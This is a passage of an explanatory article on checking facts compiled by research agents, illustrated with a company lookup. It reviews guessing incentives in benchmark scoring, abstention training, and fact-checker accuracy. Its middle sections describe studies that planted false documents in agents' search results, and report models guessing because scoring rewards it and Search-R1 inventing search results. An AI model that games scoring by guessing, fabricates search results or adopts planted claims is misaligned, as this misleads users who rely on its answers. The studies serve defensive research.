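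The paper's figures also contradict one of its examples of a calculation error. The cell is for the Chinese carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle, which the answer key lists as 38,200 yuan. According to the paper, GPT-5.5 wrongly applied a 20.2% margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan instead of the car division's 602 billion. But with the paper's figure of 4.27 million vehicles, the car division's revenue gives about 28,500 yuan per vehicle, while the whole company's gives about 36,800, which is within the accepted range. Either the published inputs or the key must be wrong. One example can't show how common such errors are, but it is a reason for caution about the calculation scores.

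The automatic grader agreed well with people on a sample of 200 cells (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), but that agreement would not reveal an error in the answer key.

### When a guess pays

Models may give unjustified values because many scoring systems reward them for it. Suppose a correct value earns 1 point, and a wrong value and a blank both earn 0. An agent that thinks it has a 30% chance of guessing Vellmark's revenue correctly can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from writing "not available". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

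*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know" on any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit. The argument also applies to models with search, because guessing still scores better when a search fails.

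The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the instructions. If the penalty is λ points and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

A blank scores 0, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

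| Chance that the value is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The agent should leave the cell blank wherever the number is negative. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the user will use it. A wrong revenue figure may do little harm in a first list of possible suppliers but a lot in a credit decision.

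Item F1 has a hidden penalty of this kind, provided that the scorer does not count "not available" as a value given. A guess adds one to the number of values given, so it raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For the Vellmark answer, which has an F1 of 0.80, a guess needs more than a 40% chance of being right. For an agent with an F1 of 0.30, it needs only more than 15%, so item F1 discourages guessing least for the agents that do worst.

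DeepWeb-Bench goes further, because "not available" can earn full marks, though only when no value is published. When a value is published, "not available" earns nothing, while a number that is far off can still earn half marks. Suppose an agent doesn't know the number but expects half marks for any reasonable attempt at a published value. If *q* is the chance that the value is unpublished, abstaining earns *q* on average and guessing earns 0.5(1 − *q*), so guessing scores higher when *q* is below one third.

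### Training an agent to leave a cell blank

The same incentive operates during training. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained a small search model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward only for matching the right answer, so declining earned nothing. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs. The original refusals were also only weakly related to missing evidence, since all the models tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

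In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of model some credit for declining to answer. They gave more credit on questions that an earlier version of the model had rarely answered correctly, and they could adjust the overall level of credit. The first three columns of numbers come from their results on three sets of multi-step questions. The last three columns apply penalties of 0, 1 and 3 points per wrong answer.

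| Credit for declining | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined, per 100 | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Moderate | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 52.9 | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| High | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 45.8 | 29.9 | −1.9 |

With moderate credit for declining to answer, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. Most users would accept that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the model lower for it. The credit needs careful design. When the researchers gave a fixed credit of just 0.05 to a model that had not first learned from examples how to search, it declined 99.9% of the questions.

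People who can't retrain a model can change what its search tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested seven off-the-shelf models with a tool that reported when its collection held no answer. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually abstained after this report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and Search-R1 invented search results. A direct instruction worked better than an explanation, and a mild warning had no useful effect. Among the models that complied, hallucinated answers fell by 84% with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

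### Pages that mislead

An agent that abstains only when it finds no evidence has no protection against a page that clearly states a false value. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* measures how often such pages change an agent's conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write credible-looking documents that supported it. They inserted these documents into the agents' private search results without publishing them on the web. They counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, but not those that only mentioned or rejected it.

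The main tests covered two open-source research systems, each with three different language models. No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one document. Documents that looked authoritative or resembled research papers were generally more persuasive, while their position in the search results made little difference. Timing mattered most, as adoption of the false conclusion rose from about 40% when the document arrived at the start of the research to 86% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, with little opportunity left to find contrary evidence.

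Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers supplied the documents as local files because they could not alter its web search. An agent may reasonably give more weight to a user's files than to a web page, so these rates may not apply to pages it finds itself.

The researchers tried two defences on one of the open-source systems. One was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. The ranges cover the three language models:

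| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Check after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but neither was reliable, and for one model the combination worked worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them as confirmation. The researchers had kept only documents that five models with search all identified as misleading when they examined each one on its own. An agent can therefore adopt a claim that models can reject when they examine it separately, though this test doesn't show how well models detect false pages in general.

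A second benchmark, *DRNOISE* (2026), found even larger effects from a single false summary. Each of its 100 tasks requires the agent to work out an answer from several business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. The researchers left the true records in place and added one ordinary-looking page that directly stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points among the four models that had done well without the page. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% to 16%. Telling the models to verify the answer again helped only partly. The test is harsher than most lookups because no true document stated the answer outright, whereas a company register would normally give Vellmark's address.

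Several copies of a false claim can mislead an agent by hiding the better source. Yang and colleagues added short paraphrases of a false answer to a collection that still contained the page with the right one. In the models they tested, eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that had been correct. In three versions of one model that they examined more closely, eight copies caused a switch to the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases when the model had retrieved the original page, and in 70% to 85% when it had not. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once they had seen an answer. The share of searches that reached the original page fell from between 53% and 72% with one copy to between 20% and 31% with eight.

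In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, by contrast, extra documents made little difference to the open-source systems. This may be because those systems received ten search results per query, while Yang and colleagues' models received only three, which a few copies can fill.

In a company lookup, outdated directory listings copied from one another could have the same effect as the paraphrases. An agent would do better to search for the company register or a recent filing than to collect more listings. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to look for the original source, its rate of switching to the false answer with eight copies fell to 29–31%.

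## How can a compiled answer be checked against its sources?

A user without an answer key can check an answer one value at a time. The procedure below combines steps from several published checkers and works for tables and prose.

1. Split the answer into claims that each name the entity, attribute, value and date. The cell "Leeds" becomes "Vellmark Instruments, the maker of laboratory balances, has its head office in Leeds today".
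2. Pair each claim with the page cited for it, if there is one.
3. Open the page and save a copy. If it does not open, record that and go to step 6.
4. Find the passage about the attribute and confirm that it concerns the right entity.
5. Compare the passage with the claim. The page may support the claim, support part of it, contradict it or not mention it.
6. Look for an independent source, even if the cited page supports the claim.
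7. Correct the value or its citation, remove the claim, or flag it for a person to review.

The Vellmark table has a wrong headquarters, taken from an outdated page, and a correct headcount that its cited page does not support. The procedure treats them as follows:

| Stage | Headquarters: Leeds | Employees: 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited page | Undated directory page | Company home page |
| Relevant passage | An address in Leeds | None |
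| Does the page support the claim? | Yes, or only partly if the checker insists on a date | No, it gives no headcount |
| Independent source | A recent company filing gives York | A trade magazine interview gives 240 in March |
| Is the value true? | No | Yes, for March |
| Action | Change to York and cite the filing | Keep 240, add the month and cite the interview |

Both corrections depend on finding a better page in step 6. A checker that stopped at step 5 would have kept the wrong value and might have deleted the right one.

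### Splitting the answer and wording the search

A table is easy to split into single facts because the row gives the entity and the column gives the attribute, but prose takes more work. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more accurate long answers, splits each sentence into single facts, then has a model rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It was founded in 1998" can't be checked until "it" is replaced with "Vellmark Instruments".

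Because the rewriting can introduce errors, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking for deep-research reports, keeps each sentence whole and fails it if any part fails. This is reasonable for scoring a report but less useful for correcting a lookup. If one sentence gives Vellmark's founder, founding year and head office, a failure does not show which of the three to fix.

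The wording of the search in step 6 also matters. In one example from *RARR*, a passage claims that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California. A checker should therefore search for "Where is Vellmark's head office?" rather than "Vellmark Leeds".

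### Ways to compare a page with a claim

Step 5 applies the "According to *P*, *s*" test of Rashkin and colleagues, who relied on human readers. Later work automated the test in several ways.

| Method | What it needs | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | A quotation or number, and the text of the page | Accepts the right number in the wrong context |
| Entailment model | A self-contained claim and a short passage | Can miss evidence spread over several passages |
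| Judge model | The page and written rules for the verdict | Depends on the rules and on how much of the page it reads |
| Search agent | A search tool, a page reader and more time | Can find the same error again on another page |

Text matching takes the least computation. WANDR's grader uses a form of it to confirm that quoted excerpts appear on the cited page. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, matches each number in a paper to a line in its experimental log. It allows small numerical differences, treats percentages and fractions as equivalent, and accepts a match up to three lines away. This works well for a log with a known layout, but web pages are less orderly. If Vellmark's home page advertised a balance with a capacity of 240 grams, a simple search for "240" would wrongly confirm the headcount.

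An entailment model is a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. *RARR* used one in 2022 to approximate the human test. For an answer *y* and a set of evidence passages *A*, its automatic score is:

score(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of the highest NLI(*e*, *s*) for any passage *e* in *A*

NLI(*e*, *s*) is the model's estimate of the probability that passage *e* implies sentence *s*. The formula uses only the best single passage, so a fact that follows from two passages together gets a low score. An age calculated from a birth date in one passage and an album's release date in another would probably fail.

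*Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports from text and images, avoids this by joining all the passages cited for a claim before testing whether they support it. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their combined citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to a supported claim. A citation is relevant if it supports the claim on its own, or if the other citations would not support the claim without it.

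Suppose the agent had cited both the company's history page and its home page for Vellmark's founding year, but only the history page gives 1998. The claim is supported, so it counts fully towards recall. The home page does not support the claim on its own, and the claim is still supported without it, so only the history page counts towards precision. An agent that adds spare links in the hope that one of them contains the fact therefore gets a lower precision score.

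Entailment models can be small. The best version of *MiniCheck* (2024) has 770 million parameters and was trained on artificial errors generated by GPT-4. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is no longer a demanding standard, but the saving still matters when there are thousands of cells to check.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the page and a set of instructions. It can follow rules that an entailment model was never trained on, such as treating an undated page as partial support for a current address. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators 93.1% of the time on whether cited sources supported a claim. The comparison used only 30 examples, so the true rate could be below 80%. The three annotators agreed with each other 78.2% of the time, which suggests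 that some examples had no clear answer.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder when the source is a full scientific paper. *RefVerifier* (2026) extracts the claims that a manuscript attributes to other papers, downloads those papers, finds the relevant passages and proposes a verdict. On real manuscripts, its verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 71% of the time. The median run took 11 minutes. Splitting and judging the claims took at most 6.3 minutes, so obtaining and searching the papers must have taken much of the time. A company register entry is shorter and easier to search, but an agent may still have to get past a paywall or a block on automated visitors.

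### Checkers that search again

Text matching, entailment models and most judges only examine the pages they are given. SAFE, a checker from 2024, runs its own searches, so it can check facts that have no citation. It splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each one, and has a language model decide from the search excerpts whether the fact holds.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies written by language models. SAFE's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 84.5% of the facts. It took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography. The study's own checker, which searches Wikipedia first and uses Google as a fallback, matched human judgments on 89.3%. The study suggests that too many search results can interfere with the judge's verdicts.

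Many results also don't help a checker judge a claim. In a human test for *VERISCORE* (2024), a similar checker, only 35.6% of first-ranked results supported or contradicted the claim, and only 13.3% of last-ranked results did. A checker that reads only the first result or two will often find no evidence either way.

These checkers did much worse on claims from deep-research reports. Huang and colleagues tested several of them on 621 sentences from reports on specialist research questions, and compared them with their own checker, DeepFact-Eval. All but the last row used GPT-4.1:

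| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher, a research agent used as a checker | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, one claim at a time | 87.2% | Not reported |

SAFE's reported precision and recall imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have done better. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. The evidence for such claims is often spread across several parts of a long paper, and checkers that rely on excerpts tend to reject a claim when they find no evidence for it.

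DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context and then searches for documents. After summarising each document, it uses follow-up questions to look for details the summary may have left out. It repeats these steps until it has enough evidence or reaches its limit. This process is probably why it did better than GPT Researcher, whose accuracy did not improve when Huang and colleagues gave it a larger search budget.

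DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage in this test. Experts revised the labels used as correct answers after reviewing verdicts from three agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. The experts could reject its verdicts, but its evidence still influenced the labels. Its lead is large enough that the difference is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the table shows.

A headcount or founding year is more like a fact in a biography than a scientific conclusion, so SAFE's 84.5% is the better guide to how such a checker would do on Vellmark. At DeepFact-Eval's prices, checking the seven values would cost about $8 one at a time or about $1.50 as a group. The real cost would probably be lower, because DeepFact-Eval processed an average of about 517,000 input tokens (pieces of words) per claim, and checking a company address should take far less reading.

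One way to save money is to check the cited page first and search again only if it doesn't support the value. But the Leeds address would pass this check. For attributes that change, such as an address or a chief executive, a new search is worthwhile even when the value passes.

Another search-based checker separates false statements from those it cannot settle. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to extract statements about numbers, dates, events, places and people from 900 reports by nine commercial systems. The agent searched the web and labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. Depending on the system, 4% to 15% of statements were wrong and 14% to 29% were unknown. Counting the unknown statements as wrong would greatly exaggerate the known errors, while leaving them out would hide how much the agent could not settle.

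The agent agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements, after the researchers combined "wrong" and "unknown" into one category. Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 of the disagreements and found the agent right in 70% of them. This suggests that the agent's accuracy was higher than 73%, but nobody reviewed the cases where the agent and the first experts had agreed.

### Separate verdicts for the citation and the value

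A checker has to record separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true, because the two results can differ, as they do for Vellmark's headquarters and headcount. Huang and colleagues also point out that checking citations misses any claim that has no citation.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, set out detailed rules for doing this. CompareDR is a benchmark that compares deep-research reports on the same task, and fact-checking is one part of it. When a claim could affect the comparison, the evaluator quotes it exactly and asks one narrow question about it. A separate model then gives two verdicts:

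- The citation verdict uses only the sources that the report cited. The options are supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited.
- The fact verdict can also use sources from a new search. It has the same options except "not cited".

The citation verdict comes first, and evidence found later cannot change it. Under these rules, Vellmark's headcount would get "insufficient material" for its citation and "supported" for the fact, because the magazine interview confirms the number but does not change the verdict on the original link. The headquarters would get "supported" for its citation, or "partial" under a strict reading, and "contradicted" for the fact.

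The checking model must also use the text of the source as evidence, not a search excerpt, its own memory or the report itself. It must preserve dates, scales and qualifications. If a paragraph contains several links, the model must first decide which of them the writer meant to support the claim. It must not count a page it can't open as contradicting the claim.

CompareDR has no separate label for a page that opens but lacks the value, so the headcount and the chief executive would both get "insufficient material". The headcount's link works but leads to the wrong page, while the chief executive's link is to an address that never existed. Separate labels would help for a lookup, because a user may want to be more suspicious of an agent that invents addresses than of one that sometimes cites the wrong page.

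The paper gives three examples of what verification can find. Gemini's agent, in a report on removing alcohol from wine, described the operating temperatures of one type of equipment but cited a study of another. The verifier found the mismatch, and the report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task allowed only research from before May 2024. One report gave only the year, 2024, for a study it cited, and the verifier found that the journal had published the study on 27 September. In the third example, official documentation confirmed a technical explanation that the evaluator had doubted, and the score rose from 4 to 5.

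The verifier also confused some publication years, and inaccessible sources sometimes led to lower scores despite the rule against this. The evaluator agreed with a human reviewer's preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports both with and without verification, so verification did not improve the benchmark's overall results. However, a preference between two long reports may not depend on any single fact, so this result is weak evidence of whether the same rules would help with an eight-fact lookup.

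Even two verdicts do not show whether the independent source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research systems, found no benchmark that tests every step from the claim to its citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A user can fill part of this gap by naming acceptable sources in the request.

### Correcting, removing or flagging a claim

*RARR* was an early attempt to automate the whole sequence, including the correction. It generates questions about a passage, retrieves five web pages for each one, and divides the pages into overlapping four-sentence extracts. It then checks whether the best extract conflicts with the passage and, if so, makes the smallest edit that removes the conflict.

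For answers to factual questions, editing raised the share of sentences that people judged fully supported from 35.4% to 43.4%. The edits preserved the original intent in 90% of passages. An editor can also raise the share of supported sentences by deleting text. An earlier editor called EFEC raised it to 48.3% but preserved the intent in only 16% of passages, often because it cut the passage to one sentence.

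A correction can also make a true claim false. One passage correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. *RARR* found a page inviting viewers to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed NBC to MeTV. The revised claim had a source, but it was wrong about the original broadcast. A single old directory page could lead a checker to replace York with Leeds in the same way. Before replacing a value, the checker should compare the dates of the two sources and confirm that they describe the same thing.

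Correcting one value can leave statements that depend on it out of date. *RARR* corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Similarly, if a profile gave Vellmark's revenue per employee, correcting the headcount would require recalculating that figure.

When the evidence is unclear, flagging is safer than editing. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to choose how many citations to flag. An automatic checker scores each citation. The researchers compare the scores with human labels on a test set, then choose a flagging threshold that should catch at least a set share of unsupported citations, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if new citations resemble those in the test set. A poor checker can still meet the target, but only by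 flagging many good citations too.

People are better at reviewing such flags when they can see the evidence. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, and mixed in hidden claims with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of these claims contained planted errors, and rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many false claims. After they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable agents, their score rose to 90.9%. A useful flag therefore includes the passage and the reason for doubt.

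### Recording the evidence while writing

A checker that starts from the finished answer has to reconstruct where each value came from. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the agent should record this while it works. They say that checking a report has become the bottleneck now that writing one takes little effort. They call an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them.

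The proposed record is a graph with three kinds of entry. A source entry contains the web address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval. A reasoning entry contains an inference and the model that made it. A claim entry contains the statement and its position in the answer. Links between entries show whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is required for another, and each supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1.

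For Vellmark's headcount, the record would contain the excerpt from the magazine interview where the agent found the number, so the checker could correct the citation without a new search. If the chief executive's name had no source entry, that would suggest it came from the model's memory.

Rasheed and colleagues also propose four measurements:

- coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims
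- soundness = citations whose source implies the claim / all citations to retrieved sources
- contradiction transparency = conflicts reported / conflicts among the retrieved sources
- audit effort = the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

Six of the seven values in the Vellmark answer have a path to a real page, so coverage is 6/7. The invented address is not among the retrieved sources, which leaves six citations. Five of these support their claims, so soundness is 5/6, and the wrong headquarters counts as sound. If the agent had also retrieved the filing that gives York as the headquarters but had not reported the conflict, contradiction transparency would be 0/1. If it had never found the filing, there would be no conflict to count, and the record would contain no sign of the error.

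Rasheed and colleagues argue that such records will still be needed with larger models, because a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. They also argue that ordinary activity logs are not enough, because a log shows which pages the agent opened but not which passage it used for each claim. The second argument seems right for a long report. For eight facts about one company, a log that kept the text of every page might be nearly as useful, because a program could search it for each value.

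The remaining objections concern overhead and delay. Rasheed and colleagues argue that automated checks on a graph take only milliseconds per claim, and that this short delay saves hours of manual checking later. They cite results from other graph-based systems and the experience of people who had to investigate a faulty research agent by hand, but they do not measure the overhead of adding such a record to a deep-research agent. The perfect scores in their worked example illustrate the formulas and are not experimental results.

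Links in a record can also be wrong. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an unmodified agent and builds a graph connecting the agent's conclusions to files, actions and checks. A language model creates these links and may misinterpret the agent's messages and tool results, so the program keeps the originals separate from the graph. A reviewer can follow a link from a conclusion and inspect the original output. The paper illustrates this with a data-analysis session and a coding session. For a web lookup, the equivalent would be to keep the text of each page as the agent saw it, so that a reviewer can check the link against that text even if the page later changes.

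Some evidence also weighs against relying on a model to cite as it writes. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared models that write text and citations together with systems that add or check citations afterwards. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, citing while writing scored higher for citation correctness (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the required citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. Across all four datasets, human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 69% of outputs with citations written alongside the text and 78% of those with citations added afterwards.

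Nearly all these tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now well out of date. They also tested how well a model produces citation markers, whereas a program can save pages and excerpts without the model's help. The two approaches can work together. *ScientistOne* requires its writer to tag the evidence for each claim while writing, then checks the tags and drops any claim marked "unsourced". For a lookup, it would be safer to mark such a claim for review, since dropping it would remove Vellmark's chief executive from the table even though the answer is correct.

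### Finding what the answer leaves out

Checking whether the sources support a claim and checking whether the claim is true both start from what the answer says, so neither can find an attribute the agent omitted. A record of sources has the same limitation. If the agent never opened Vellmark's accounts, the record has no entry for them.

Finding omissions requires a list made from the user's request. CompareDR uses this approach for whole reports. Its evaluation criteria are fixed before it reads any report, and 669 of the 1,099 criteria concern whether the report does what the task asked. For a lookup, the list is simply the requested attributes, and the check has four steps:

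1. List every attribute in the request, without looking at the answer.
2. Mark each one as given, "not available" or missing.
3. For each attribute without a value, search the source most likely to publish it.
4. Add the value if the search finds it. Otherwise write "not available" and list the places searched.

The checker's list of facts must come from the request because an agent might drop a whole column. A Vellmark table without a revenue column would look complete, and a checker that took its list from the table would miss the gap.

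In the Vellmark table, the revenue cell contains "not available". The checker would look for the company's filed accounts, find revenue of £31 million and add it. If earlier checks had already corrected the headquarters and found proper sources for the headcount and the chief executive, the answer would have seven correct values out of eight before this addition. Its F1 would be 0.93, compared with 0.62 if the user had deleted every unsupported value. Adding the revenue would raise it to 1.00.

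## How far can the checker be trusted?

The corrected Vellmark answer is right only if the checker made no mistakes, and real checkers make many. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed every claim that an automatic verifier had refuted.

Their system answers medical questions and is not a web agent. GPT-5.4 wrote answers to 160 cardiology questions from memory. The verifier, a cheaper model called GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and compared each claim with five passages from European clinical guidelines. GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim the verifier refuted, and the verifier checked the new version, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested four ways of retrieving the passages, running each three times. In the first round of checks, the verifier refuted 606 claims, many of them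 repeats of the same claim.

| Result of the audit | Refuted claims | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 (47%) | 59 |
| Verifier error: the guidelines agree with the claim | 235 (39%) | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 (8%) | 18 |
| Follows another version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 |

Fewer than half of the claims the verifier refuted were hallucinations, so treating every refuted claim as one would overstate the number of hallucinations it found about twofold. The share is only 37% if each distinct claim is counted once. The last row of the table covers cases like a headcount that was right in last year's filing but not in this year's.

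The audit's labels are open to some doubt. A doctor confirmed the 59 distinct hallucinations but apparently did not review the 235 claims labelled as verifier errors. When GPT-5.4 repeated the check with the same passages, it also refuted 113 of them. Even if all 113 were hallucinations, about a third of the claims the original verifier refuted would not be.

Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier refuted by mistake, 15 became wrong when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 1.7% of final answers, but they counted only claims that the verifier was still refuting at the end.

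To look for errors the verifier had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included claims GPT-5.4 had disputed. After weighting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. With about seven accepted claims per answer, that is roughly one undetected error in every four answers.

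### The labels used to test checkers

Most tests of checkers compare their verdicts with labels from human annotators. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets in which people marked whether evidence supports a claim. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task had a macro-F1 of only about 80%, which is the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

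These models are long out of date, but the causes of their errors are still relevant. Li and colleagues examined 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5. In 66% of them, the model had overlooked or misread details such as names, dates and numbers, or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an extract. Instructions to be stricter mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

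The right label is not always obvious either. One claim in AttributionBench is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 it will have been 24 years since Ireland last played in the finals. The annotators marked the claim as supported and the model rejected it. Li and colleagues say the label is wrong because the extract can't establish the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotators seem to have been right.

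Faulty labels can change which checker looks best. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used language models to pick out 344 examples where a model gave a plausible argument against the label, then reviewed those by hand. Of the 1,749 examples, they found that 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous ones depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". Others required outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

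Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second to fifth place among nine systems, with a macro-F1 of 81.2%. OpenAI's o1 had been just behind MiniCheck and was now four points ahead. MiniCheck was only half a point behind the fourth-place system, so the exact ranks mean little. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 achieved the study's best result, 88.7%. The cleaning may have favoured language models, because people reviewed only labels that a model had disputed.

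Huang and colleagues' review of their own checker has the same weakness. They examined only cases where it disagreed with the labels of older benchmarks, and such a review can hardly lower the checker's estimated accuracy. The estimate rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench.

### Why agreement is higher on table cells

Judging table cells is easier than checking prose. The judge compares an agent's value with an entry in the key, and the row and column already show what the value refers to. Judges of this kind had about 98% agreement with experts in WideSearch and a kappa of 0.82 in DeepWeb-Bench. A checker of prose has to work out what the sentence claims, find the relevant passage, and decide whether differences in wording matter. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an expert agreed with the judge least often on refuted claims. The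 two often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

Many cells also need no judgment. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) scores the fields of bibliographic references, which are much like cells. Exact or normalised text matching settled 94.1% of the fields. A judge model handled the rest and agreed with a person on only 80.4% of a sample of 521 fields. If the text matching were always right, the combined procedure would agree with a person on about 99% of all fields. High overall agreement on cells is therefore weak evidence that a checker judges the difficult ones well.

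Checking a cell against its cited page is harder than checking it against an answer key, because the checker has to read the page. It is easier when the facts are short. The error rates in AttributionBench imply that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, identified 80% of the unsupported claims in AttributedQA, which has short claims and evidence, but only 47% in ExpertQA, which has specialist questions.

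Clear categories help too. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small model sorted citations into categories along five dimensions. It agreed with the majority vote of three annotators at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88, and the annotators also agreed well with each other.

### Few errors, many false flags

A checker can have high overall accuracy even if most of its flags are false or it misses most of the errors. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 attributes, of which 100 are unsupported, and correctly judges 90% of the supported attributes and 90% of the unsupported ones.

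| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 180 of the 1,000 attributes (18%) as unsupported, when only 100 (10%) are. Half of the flags are false, so a user who deleted every flagged value would lose 90 supported ones. If only 10 of the attributes were unsupported, the checker would flag 9 of them along with 99 supported ones, and 92% of its flags would be false.

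A checker that flagged only 20 of the 100 unsupported attributes, and wrongly flagged 18 of the 900 supported ones, would miss four out of five errors. It would still be right on 90.2% of attributes, slightly more than the checker in the table. A program that approved every attribute would be right on 90%.

Real checkers can differ as much. In Huang and colleagues' test on research reports, SAFE was less accurate than GPT Researcher, but the two checkers' precision and recall imply that SAFE identified about 80% of the unsupported claims and GPT Researcher only about a quarter.

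The cardiology verifier also looks better on overall accuracy than on finding errors. If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims it accepted were wrong, it missed about 450 errors and caught 284, or 39% of the errors. Because the 3.2% is uncertain, that share could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. At 3.2%, the verifier was right about 95% of the time, which is no better than approving every claim.

### Correcting the reported rate

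If a checker's error rates are known, a formula can correct its total. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported attributes that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of supported attributes that it accepts. The reported rate combines correct and false flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

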